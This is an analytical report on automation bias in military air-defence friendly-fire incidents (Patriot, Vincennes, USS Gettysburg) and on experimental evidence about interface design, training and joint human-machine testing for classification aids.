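US Army Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

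Ding says these incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That count includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. The two shoot-downs alone made up a sixth of the engagements.

The Patriot's software produced wrong classifications itself, whereas on the Vincennes people had attached a wrong label to accurate data. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like incoming ballistic missiles. Ding considers this relevant to the F/A-18 but not to the other two incidents. The software could also mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and this seems a better explanation for the Tornado. Testers had discovered that flaw before the war, but the Army had neither fixed it nor covered it in operator training.

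A working IFF system could have exposed such mistakes. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot in 2005 and found that its IFF had performed poorly, as it had in training exercises. The task force said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support for a robust fix.

A hypothetical example shows why a known IFF fault matters so much. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and the crew fires unless an IFF reply identifies the aircraft as friendly. If IFF fails for 5% of friendly aircraft, the crews would fire on an average of 0.5 friendly aircraft per 10,000 friendly flights past the batteries. If it fails for half of them, the average rises to five, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

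The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. In automatic mode, the crew would have had even less time to intervene. Ding does not say which mode the batteries were using. He describes the crews as relatively inexperienced and too reliant on the system's output.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help if operators had evidence the software lacked, or at least time to look for some. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have prevented many of the errors, because problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) left them with little information or time. More control would probably have helped only if IFF and communication with other units had also improved.

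After the shoot-downs, the Army Research Laboratory began a project to examine how alert Patriot crews were. It eventually widened the project to cover 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming operators too much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, thought the main obstacle was the way the Army bought the system. Engineers had automated what they could and left the difficult cases to operators. Nobody tested whether operators could handle them until it was too late to change the basic design. Ding's account of Patriot relies heavily on Hawley's work and an interview with him, so the agreement among its sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

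### How USS Gettysburg mistook two jets for cruise missiles

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking the ships that night. The cruiser shot down the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. A missile fired at the second jet missed, passing one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

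The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times quote it at length. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Preceding weeks | The Gettysburg has repeated faults in its IFF and its Link 16 data link |
| About 17:00, 21 December | The carrier group launches planned strikes on Yemen |
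| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected; commanders reassign some strike jets to air defence |
| Shortly before the engagements | A helicopter landing on the Gettysburg forces the crew to reduce the ship's radar coverage |
| 23:25–23:26 GMT | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets and targets a third without firing |
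| Next few minutes | The carrier group learns of possible friendly fire, but the officer in charge of its watch gives no order to stop |

The Gettysburg's IFF intermittently displayed old replies, failed to show replies to the current encrypted military query, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network ships use to share sensor data. The people on watch did not know it was malfunctioning. Friendly aircraft report their own positions over Link 16, which should have provided another check, but it was also unreliable. A radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

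A missing IFF reply is useful evidence only if the equipment works. In the earlier example where 5% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, a missing reply multiplied the odds that a track was hostile by about 20. If the ship's own IFF is broken, it receives no replies from any aircraft, so a missing reply does not help distinguish hostile aircraft from friendly ones. A sailor who did not know about the fault might raise the estimated chance that a track was hostile from 20% to 83%, when it should have stayed at 20%.

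Observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Once a crew has ruled out friendly aircraft, it will read even ambiguous evidence as a sign of attack. For example, a jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships, much as an anti-ship missile does. With reduced radar coverage, the crew may also have missed the jets' earlier flight paths, which could have shown where they came from.

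These facts explain fairly well why the crew did not recognise the jets as friendly, but not how "unknown" became "cruise missile". The public accounts do not say whether software proposed that classification, an operator chose it, or the crew inferred it from the expected attack. The case therefore can't show that a classifier misled the crew. It is clearer evidence that people trusted equipment more than its condition warranted, mostly because nobody had told them about its condition.

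The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier group but had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. It had operated with the group for only 7 of the previous 45 days. Not every unit received the air-defence briefing, and the air-defence commander had not fully approved it. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that he was surprised when commanders reassigned the strike jets, and he called his superiors to object. Although he knew about the change, his crew still lacked a correct picture of which aircraft remained in the air.

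### Almost five minutes without an order to cease fire

The carrier group's staff first saw signs of trouble at 23:25, when their lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised the group's watch, did not order the Gettysburg to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement. The investigation also found that people had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire.

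The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so even an immediate order would probably have come too late for the first jet. It might have prevented or broken off the engagement of the second, and it would have protected the third, which the ship had targeted but did not fire on. The delay left other aircraft in danger after people had reason to suspect a mistake, but it does not explain the original mistake.

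A friendly-fire warning could be wrong, and an unnecessary ceasefire during a real missile attack could lead to the loss of a ship. Holding fire on one target while someone checks it would be less risky than stopping all defensive fire. This would work only if the crew could quickly link the radio warning to the right track, which was difficult with Link 16 and IFF failing.

The investigation concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also accepted responsibility for failing to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and the group's lack of practice.

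### Three F-15s over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, although the term "air defences" had suggested a ground-based missile system. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single pilot might have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The US military was still investigating in March and had not confirmed either account. Without findings on what the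 pilot's displays showed, what controllers said or whether IFF worked, the incident is not evidence for or against automated classification.

### Operator bias, faulty software or poor command

Early reports on the Vincennes inquiry blamed the crew. Time's *blaming men not machines* summarised leaked findings that sailors under pressure had misread radar data and given their captain false information. Ding argues that investigators who focus on the last few minutes overlook decisions made years earlier, when officials and contractors designed the software with little help from the people who would use it.

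Ding calls this the software development lifecycle theory and contrasts it with two older ones. According to "normal accidents" theory, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, whereas "high reliability" theory holds that experienced staff in a well-run organisation can prevent them. Ding accepts that both explain parts of these cases, but thinks neither adequately covers how armed forces buy software.

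He criticises the "waterfall" model, in which developers set requirements, design the software, build it and test it, in that order. Operators usually see the software late, when changes are expensive. Tests may also be unrealistic. In July 1988, government auditors reported, from interviews conducted before the Vincennes shoot-down, that crews testing Aegis could work out the general direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. Such a test is a poor measure of whether a crew can find one airliner among possible attackers.

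The theory fits the Patriot case best. The Army knew about the IFF problem before the war, so the failure was predictable, and better-trained crews could not have fixed the problem. Better displays might have helped on the Vincennes, but the air-warfare officer had the correct altitude in front of him and did not look at it. An altitude indicator on the large screen might have let Rogers check the altitude without relying on that officer.

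Ding's cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk of accidents. If, say, 95% of military systems came from waterfall projects, three accidents chosen at random would all involve such systems about 86% of the time, even if the model had no effect on accident risk. Ding also describes a success, the planning software that the US Air Force used for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious outage within 12 hours. But the software scheduled flights rather than identifying targets. A 12-hour repair would not have helped the Vincennes during a seven-minute engagement, though it could have helped the Gettysburg, whose faults had persisted for weeks.

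Official accounts of the Gettysburg shoot-down differ in emphasis. A public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes it to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the carrier group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. At a briefing TWZ attended, however, Navy officials said that the IFF software problem also affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

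If the fault was widespread, it probably could not cause a shoot-down by itself. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the wider campaign, and most did not shoot down a friendly jet. The Gettysburg's lack of practice with the group helps explain the difference, as does the fact that its crew did not know about the fault. But working IFF might have stopped the engagement despite those weaknesses. The Navy has since changed both the software and the training, including 15 new training initiatives, so a long period without another shoot-down would not show which change helped more.

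Operator bias took a different form in each case. The Patriot crews may have shown automation bias in the usual sense. The Vincennes crew trusted one another's reports over the computer's measurements. People on the Gettysburg seem to have relied on the absence of a friendly marking. Telling crews to trust the system less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it could have made the Vincennes crew even less likely to check the altitude on the screen.

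### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study the engagements that went wrong and rarely count the aircraft that crews identified correctly, but the Vincennes inquiry contains an exception. In the month to 2 July 1988, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. The area's Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, or about 7,600 in 30 days at that rate. Crews therefore appear to have usually recognised airliners without needing to challenge them, although most were probably easy to recognise because they flew high or did not come from Iran.

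Those figures do not give an error rate for difficult cases. Calculating one would require the number of airliners that flew low towards an American ship from an airport that fighters also used, and ideally the number that did so during a battle. There may have been very few. One shoot-down in 10,000 such approaches would suggest a rare failure, and one in ten that the whole procedure was unsafe.

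Near misses can also easily go unrecorded. On 8 June 1988, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and almost collided with another airliner. The inquiry had a record of this because air traffic controllers in Dubai made a formal protest. In Iraq, a pilot complained that Patriot radars were "locking us up on a regular basis", but Ding gives no count of those events. If an operator corrects a wrong label before anyone fires, there may be no record.

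Accident reports about friendly fire also leave out the harm that can result from not firing. An Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake in 1987, and that attack influenced Rogers' decision to fire. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a software timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. A change that makes crews or software slower to fire could prevent another shootdown like the one by the Vincennes but allow more attacks like these. Judging such a change requires figures for both mistaken shootdowns and failures to stop real attacks.

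Even a detailed inquiry may not establish what people saw. The Vincennes tapes recorded the aircraft's track and many operators' button presses, but investigators could not recover the console actions of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer. They had to rely on memories, some of which were demonstrably wrong. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but it did not fall to that altitude until 33 seconds after the impact.

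The first official accounts of a shootdown can be wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Crowe had presumably repeated what the ship reported, so the public was told the crew's mistaken beliefs as facts.

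## Which interface and training measures reduce errors

The most direct way to protect operators from a classifier's mistakes is to automate less. Slides from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, list this as one of three remedies for operators taking over poorly from automation. With less automation, the software only helps with the diagnosis, which limits the damage from its failures but also reduces its benefits.

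Other measures keep the automation but change what operators see, can check or practise. These measures can change how often operators accept advice without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose an aid gives a yes-or-no answer on each of 100 tracks and is right on 80. An operator makes an error by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one.

| Effect of the measure | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors per 100 tracks |
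| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 50% | 18 |
| Operator accepts more of everything | 95% | 75% | 19 |
| Operator accepts less of everything | 80% | 30% | 22 |
| Operator tells right from wrong better | 95% | 25% | 9 |

Trust ratings and overall acceptance rates can't show whether operators became better at telling right advice from wrong advice. Researchers have to report responses to each separately to show this, and not all do.

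### Showing the evidence for and against an identity

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype decision-support system for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. The prototype showed a selected track's movement over time and the evidence for and against a possible assessment of that track. The experienced personnel whom Liebhaber and Feher studied tended to explain away data that conflicted with their first guess, which is harder to do if the conflicting data stay on the screen.

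For Flight 655, the display's evidence for "fighter" would have included the reported military IFF reply and the warnings of an attack. Its evidence against would have included the steady climb, which might have led someone to question the reports of a descent. But the display would still have shown the stray IFF reply as strong evidence for a fighter.

Morrison and colleagues, who developed the prototype, tested it with eight teams of experienced naval officers in simulated coastal peacekeeping missions. The teams used their existing displays either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they exchanged fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

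This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants were officers doing something close to their real job. But the prototype combined several displays, so we can't tell from the test how much the panel of evidence contributed. None of the three results measures how often teams treated harmless aircraft as threats, which was the error aboard the Vincennes. A display that makes officers quicker to defend the ship could reduce missed attacks but leave that error unchanged or make it more common.

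### Explaining the machine's advice

A system is transparent if its display shows what the automation is doing or why. The National Academies slides call transparency one of the great successes of automation research, and perhaps a "free lunch", and report that it made automation failures less harmful in 12 of 15 studies. However, many transparency studies do not have participants judge recommendations. In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants responded to the automation's proposals in only six studies (35%).

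*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the clearer successes. In the experiment, 193 students and other volunteers each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, adjusted for hazards such as thunderstorms. It was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. All participants saw the aid's final scores, and half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the score.

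Participants with the fuller display more often both accepted a correct plan and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate (94% against 88%). They reached a correct decision in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and rated their workload at 53.0 out of 100 instead of 57.6. The gain in accuracy came mainly with the less reliable aid. Overall, the fuller display did not help participants reject wrong plans. With the 90% reliable aid, they accepted about a third of the wrong plans whichever display they had.

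In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) found less benefit in a task closer to a ship's radar watch. Their 126 online participants steered a ship among six others and had to identify which one was hunting or shadowing them. After five moves, an aid began highlighting the most likely suspect. It raised accuracy to 75%, about 25 percentage points higher than without the aid, and participants needed about 16 moves instead of 20. But the aid alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better by always following it.

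Half of the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason for the advice, for example that a ship had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. The explanation raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but did not significantly change accuracy, the number of moves or the response to wrong advice. Participants seem to have read it, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before.

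Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of transparency in a task where students steered a ship to avoid a collision. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took account of the "rules of the road", which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed correct advice to turn left, against those rules, 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid ignored the rules. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study.

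A designer would hope for both changes, but they come from comparing separate studies. The studies used different students, and the aid's method of choosing a turn had changed along with the explanation, so the experiment can't show that the explanation caused the improvement.

In the second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of 56 students the aid's confidence in each recommendation. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice or how safely they steered. The table shows how people responded to wrong advice in the three randomised comparisons.

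| Experiment | Extra information | Wrong advice followed without it | Wrong advice followed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 90% reliable aid | Hazards counted and their effect on the score | 33% | 35% |
| Patton and colleagues | A sentence giving the reason | 68% | 74% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | A confidence percentage | 51% | 61% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, so they don't show that explanations make people more gullible, but they also give no sign that explanations protected anyone against wrong advice.

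The experiments differed in how much the extra information helped people check the aid. Gegoff and colleagues' fuller display exposed the aid's particular weaknesses. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, and if the aid had misjudged the storm's effect, the number on the chart did not match the one on the map. Without the fuller display, participants had to do the calculation themselves. The fuller display also saved time, which written explanations often do not, and Gegoff and colleagues suggest this was because it used icons.

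The explanatory sentence in Patton and colleagues' study mostly described something participants could already see. Participants who found the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the explanation. The count of moves gave some indication of how strong the evidence was, but participants trying to remember the paths of six ships may have had little attention left for it.

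The confidence percentages in the collision task were a poor guide to the aid's accuracy. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's accuracy ranged from 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. Students had little reason to treat a problem marked "67%" differently from one marked "77%", although the aid was wrong on about two-fifths of problems like the first and never on problems like the second. Percentages that matched the aid's accuracy more closely might have worked.

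An explanation also has no effect if operators don't read it. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants with the 90% reliable aid scrutinised the extra information less, but they could not confirm this without eye tracking. In the experiments with Israeli personnel, more detail closed the gap between AI and human sources, but it isn't clear that people also became better at rejecting bad recommendations.

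### Marking the advice that is likely to be wrong

A system can warn the operator about doubtful answers instead of explaining every one. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested this with 98 students and included 93 in the analysis. Each student viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope, identified each as a warship or merchant vessel, and judged its heading. A talking aid called SAM answered first. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze, and always wrong in fog.

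The researchers told all participants that SAM performed poorly in haze and worse in fog, especially at long range. For one group, SAM also spoke with a rising, questioning tone whenever it was about to give a wrong type or heading. A second group heard rising and falling tones at random, and a third heard a monotone.

The score, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, and zero means they could not tell them apart. Students who heard the meaningful tone scored 4.54, those who heard random tones scored 2.16 and those who heard the monotone scored 2.06. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, a score of 2.06 corresponds to accepting about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice, while 4.54 corresponds to about 99% and 1%. Giving SAM a humanlike face made no difference.

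The students didn't use all the information in the general warning. SAM's published reliability at each distance implies that in haze it was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones, so weather and distance together predicted every error. Students could have discovered this because they saw the right answer after each ship. Those without the meaningful tone still made many mistakes, which suggests that a warning works better when the system attaches it to a particular answer. The experiment can't show how much the general warning helped, because everyone received it.

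SAM's questioning tone was also far more informative than any real warning. It marked every error and no correct answer, and it showed whether the type or the heading was wrong. There were only two types of ship, so a student who heard SAM say "warship" in a questioning tone knew the ship was a merchant vessel. A real classifier with this information could correct its own errors.

Software that marks doubtful labels could increase errors if it leaves too many wrong labels unmarked and operators stop checking those. In a hypothetical example, a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 tracks, and an operator without warnings catches half of those errors, letting 50 through. With warnings, the operator catches 90% of the marked errors but stops checking unmarked labels. If the software marks 70 of the 100 errors, 37 get through. If it marks only 40, 64 get through, which is more than without warnings.

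Warnings about the equipment may be easier to get right than warnings about individual labels. A message that the IFF was malfunctioning could have stopped the crew of USS Gettysburg from treating a missing reply as evidence, even though it could not have identified which tracks were friendly. Each message takes attention, however. Carter and colleagues did not measure workload, so their experiment can't show how much frequent warnings would add to a busy crew's workload.

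### Giving operators a way to check

A checking tool lets operators test the machine's answer when they choose. Bowden, Long and Loft studied one in simulated air traffic control (*Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools*, 2024). The tool let participants draw a line between two aircraft to see whether the aircraft would pass too close together. One group detected conflicts by hand with the tool, a second had automatic conflict detection and the tool, and a third had only the automation.

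When the automation missed a conflict, participants with the tool stepped in faster than those with only the automation, and they made fewer false alarms. They were still slower than participants who worked manually with the same tool. Both groups with the tool began using it on the missed conflict at about the same time, so the delay seems to have come after participants noticed a possible problem. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants then had to decide whether to believe the tool or the automation, which had never been wrong before.

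The result separates two problems with taking over that call for different design fixes. Operators who look too late need a better prompt to look, while those who look in time but hesitate may need to know in advance which source to believe. The second problem is fairly simple in air traffic control, because the line was always right, but operations rooms seldom have an equally reliable tool for establishing identity.

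A voluntary tool also depends on the operator suspecting something. In the earlier invented example of 120 tracks an hour, checking every track at 10 seconds each would take one person 20 minutes of every hour, so a busy operator would have to choose which ones to check. If the software has labelled an attacker as an airliner, that track may be among the last the operator checks.

### Automation that adjusts to the operator's load

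Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload drops. It is meant to relieve the operator during a raid without leaving them idle and out of practice for the rest of the watch.

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a form of adaptive automation for warships that divides work by task and by object. The software could, for instance, identify distant airliners while the operator identifies everything close to the ship. This is more flexible than automating the whole job, and the operator can keep the tracks that matter most. But the operator must remember which groups of tracks are assigned to the software, or an object could go unexamined because the operator wrongly assumes the software is handling it.

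The system also needs a reliable sign that the operator is overloaded, and the ratings that Griffiths and colleagues collected did not provide one. Counting tracks is simpler but doesn't account for differences between operators. Handing tasks back and forth also adds to workload, which in Rowan's experiments stayed raised for a while after each switch.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied the handoff between pilot and automation without measuring workload directly. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. The software estimated workload from the tasks in progress and those due in the next five seconds. It could include upcoming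 tasks because it had the experiment's script, but a warship's software would have no such script for an attack.

Every pilot tried four versions for 10 minutes each. The software either took and returned tasks by itself (forced) or suggested a change that the pilot could refuse (voluntary). The display either showed only the switches (opaque) or added a panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for a change (transparent).

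| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the current situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

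Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs, but their study is poor evidence for hiding information from operators until the contradiction in its results is resolved. They conclude that transparency raised workload, harmed multitasking and weakened prediction. On average, however, pilots rated their workload about the same in all four versions, and with the transparent display they multitasked more efficiently and predicted better. Only their understanding of the current situation was worse. The researchers may have misread a sign, because their analysis reverses the sign of some scores and gives others negative weights.

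The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, since pilots did better on the radio task and understood the situation better when they could refuse a change. Part of the improvement in understanding may be because one of the questions was which tasks the software had recently taken over, and people remember changes they approved themselves. However, voluntary handoffs slightly lowered pilots' scores for noticing what was on the screen.

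Pilots spent less time looking at the automated fuel task when handoffs were voluntary. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, but it could equally be a sign of complacency. The automation performed at about 80%, so it made mistakes, but the experiment did not measure whether pilots found them. The experiment also had no condition with fixed automation or without automation, so it can compare ways of handing over tasks but can't show that adaptive automation reduces errors.

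### Practising with an aid that fails

The periscope experiment suggests that telling operators an aid can fail is often not enough. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether experiencing failures helps. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some of them encountered rare failures of the aid.

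Those participants later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but still not all of it. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, although some who checked too little still avoided the error. The evidence that practice with failures increases checking is therefore clearer than the evidence that it prevents commission errors. The experiment was small, and a plant fault leaves more time for checking than a missile does.

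The benefit may also wear off. Suppose an aid fails 20% of the time in training, so a sailor leaves expecting 80% reliability, but at sea the aid gives only correct answers. With the simple learning rule that Strickland and colleagues examined and a learning rate of 0.05, the sailor's estimate would reach 97% after forty tracks. That is sensible if the aid really has become that reliable, but if the tracks were only easier than usual, the sailor has lost the caution that the training was meant to produce and would need another drill.

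Too many failures in training could teach crews to reject a good classifier. Trainers can limit this by giving the failures causes that crews can learn to recognize, such as a faulty transponder or crossing tracks, instead of making them random. Crews can then doubt the classifier when those causes are present rather than all the time.

Ordinary use of an aid does not replace practice without it. When Patton and colleagues removed their aid for the last two trials, participants did worse than they had before using it. The explanations did not clearly prevent this decline. Participants who had received them got 50% of answers right, compared with 39% for those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance.

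Comparisons between groups that happen to have different training are weaker evidence than these experiments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and names training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias. But the two services also differ in their equipment, missions and crews, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg were also both Aegis ships. Likewise, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they were also better at recognising aircraft.

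### What each measure may make worse

A crew that often misses attackers needs different help from one that often challenges airliners. The middle column gives the best-supported benefit of each measure and who showed it. The risks in the last column are mostly inferred from how the measures work, because few of the experiments were large or long enough to detect them.

| Measure | Error or problem it reduced | Error it may increase |
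| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for and against an identity | Late recognition of threats and too few defensive actions (naval officers) | Treating harmless aircraft as threats |
| Showing the calculation behind advice | Rejecting right advice, mainly from a less reliable aid (students and volunteers) | Accepting wrong advice because it comes with a reason |
| Marking doubtful answers | Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, when every mark was correct (students) | Missing errors that carry no mark |
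| Voluntary checking tool | Slow takeover and false alarms (participants in simulated air traffic control) | Acting late while deciding which source to believe |
| Adaptive automation with voluntary handoffs | Poor understanding of the current situation, compared with forced handoffs (Army aviators) | Overlooking failures in tasks the software has taken over |
| Practice with failures | Too little checking of advice (participants in a simulated process plant) | Rejecting right advice, or checking for too long |

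## How operator and machine are tested together

An operator using a classifier may be more or less accurate than the classifier alone, so the classifier's accuracy does not show how accurate the operator will be. In Patton and colleagues' ship-watching task, people who used the aid were right less often than the aid alone. In other tasks, people catch enough of the software's mistakes to do better than it does. Operators and software therefore have to be tested together, including on cases the software gets wrong.

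Hospitals face the same problem. Researchers at Ohio State University tested three AI tools on ten historical patient cases with more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Accurate recommendations improved performance, misleading ones worsened it, and explanations did not reliably offset the harm. The researchers want joint testing to be a minimum requirement before anyone uses such tools in safety-critical work. The problem is also common outside hospitals. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reports a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks.

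### Operator alone, machine alone and both together

A basic test compares three conditions on similar sets of tracks.

| Who decides | What testers learn |
| --- | --- |
| Operator alone | How well trained people do without the software, including on tracks it would get wrong |
| Machine alone | How often the software is right at the threshold the ship would use |
| Operator with machine | Whether the pair does better than either one alone |

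Leaving out a test condition can change the conclusion. Suppose operators classify 84% of tracks correctly alone and 90% with a classifier that is right 93% of the time on its own. A tester who never ran the classifier alone would report that it improved the operators' accuracy by six points, while one who never ran the operators alone would report that adding them lowered accuracy by three points.

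People also get better with practice, so half the operators should start with the software and half without it. If everyone works unaided first, some of the later improvement will come from knowing the task.

Testing at realistic target rates takes a long time. If one track in 200 is hostile, a test with 50 hostile tracks needs 10,000 tracks, which would take one person about 69 hours at 25 seconds each. Testers can save time by making hostile tracks more common, but people search harder when they often find something, so the test can make a crew look more alert than it would be at sea. One compromise is to use many hostile tracks to measure how well operators recognise them, then run a few long watches with very few hostile tracks to see whether operators keep looking.

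The test also has to include software failures that come without warning, both missed targets and wrong labels, and testers need to report the results for those cases separately. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports results this way for an experiment with 20 participants. Participants told cancers from harmless features best when the computer's cue was correct, less well when there was no cue, and worst when the cue was wrong. If most cues are correct, an overall average can hide a lot of harm from the wrong ones.

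*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* shows why the participants should be the people who will use the system. A diagnostic aid clearly improved novices' detection of threats but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were already much better. A test on novices alone would have shown a benefit that might not carry over to working screeners. But the evidence that the aid affected the two groups differently was only borderline (p = 0.06), so the screeners may have gained a little.

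Testers can also distort the result after the test by choosing whose data to keep. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time. They dropped four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the aid was wrong, because they took the low scores as a sign that these students were not engaged. That may be reasonable in a study of how people process information, but in a military test the same rule would remove the operators most likely to accept a wrong label.

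### Measuring sensitivity, misuse and disuse

An operator can raise the hit rate simply by calling more tracks hostile, which also raises the false-alarm rate. Psychologists separate this willingness to raise an alarm from the ability to tell hostile tracks from harmless ones. They call the ability sensitivity and measure it with d′, the score used in the periscope experiment:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

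The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. An operator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12.

An operator with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% also has a d′ of 2.12. The two are equally good at telling tracks apart, but the second is readier to call one hostile. A second statistic, c, captures that difference:

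c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The response criterion, c, is about +0.22 for the first operator and −0.22 for the second, and negative values mean a greater readiness to raise an alarm. With 10 hostile and 1,000 harmless aircraft, the first operator would find 8 attackers and raise 100 false alarms, while the second would find 9 and raise 200. Both operators have the same d′, so a report that gives only d′ would not show this difference.

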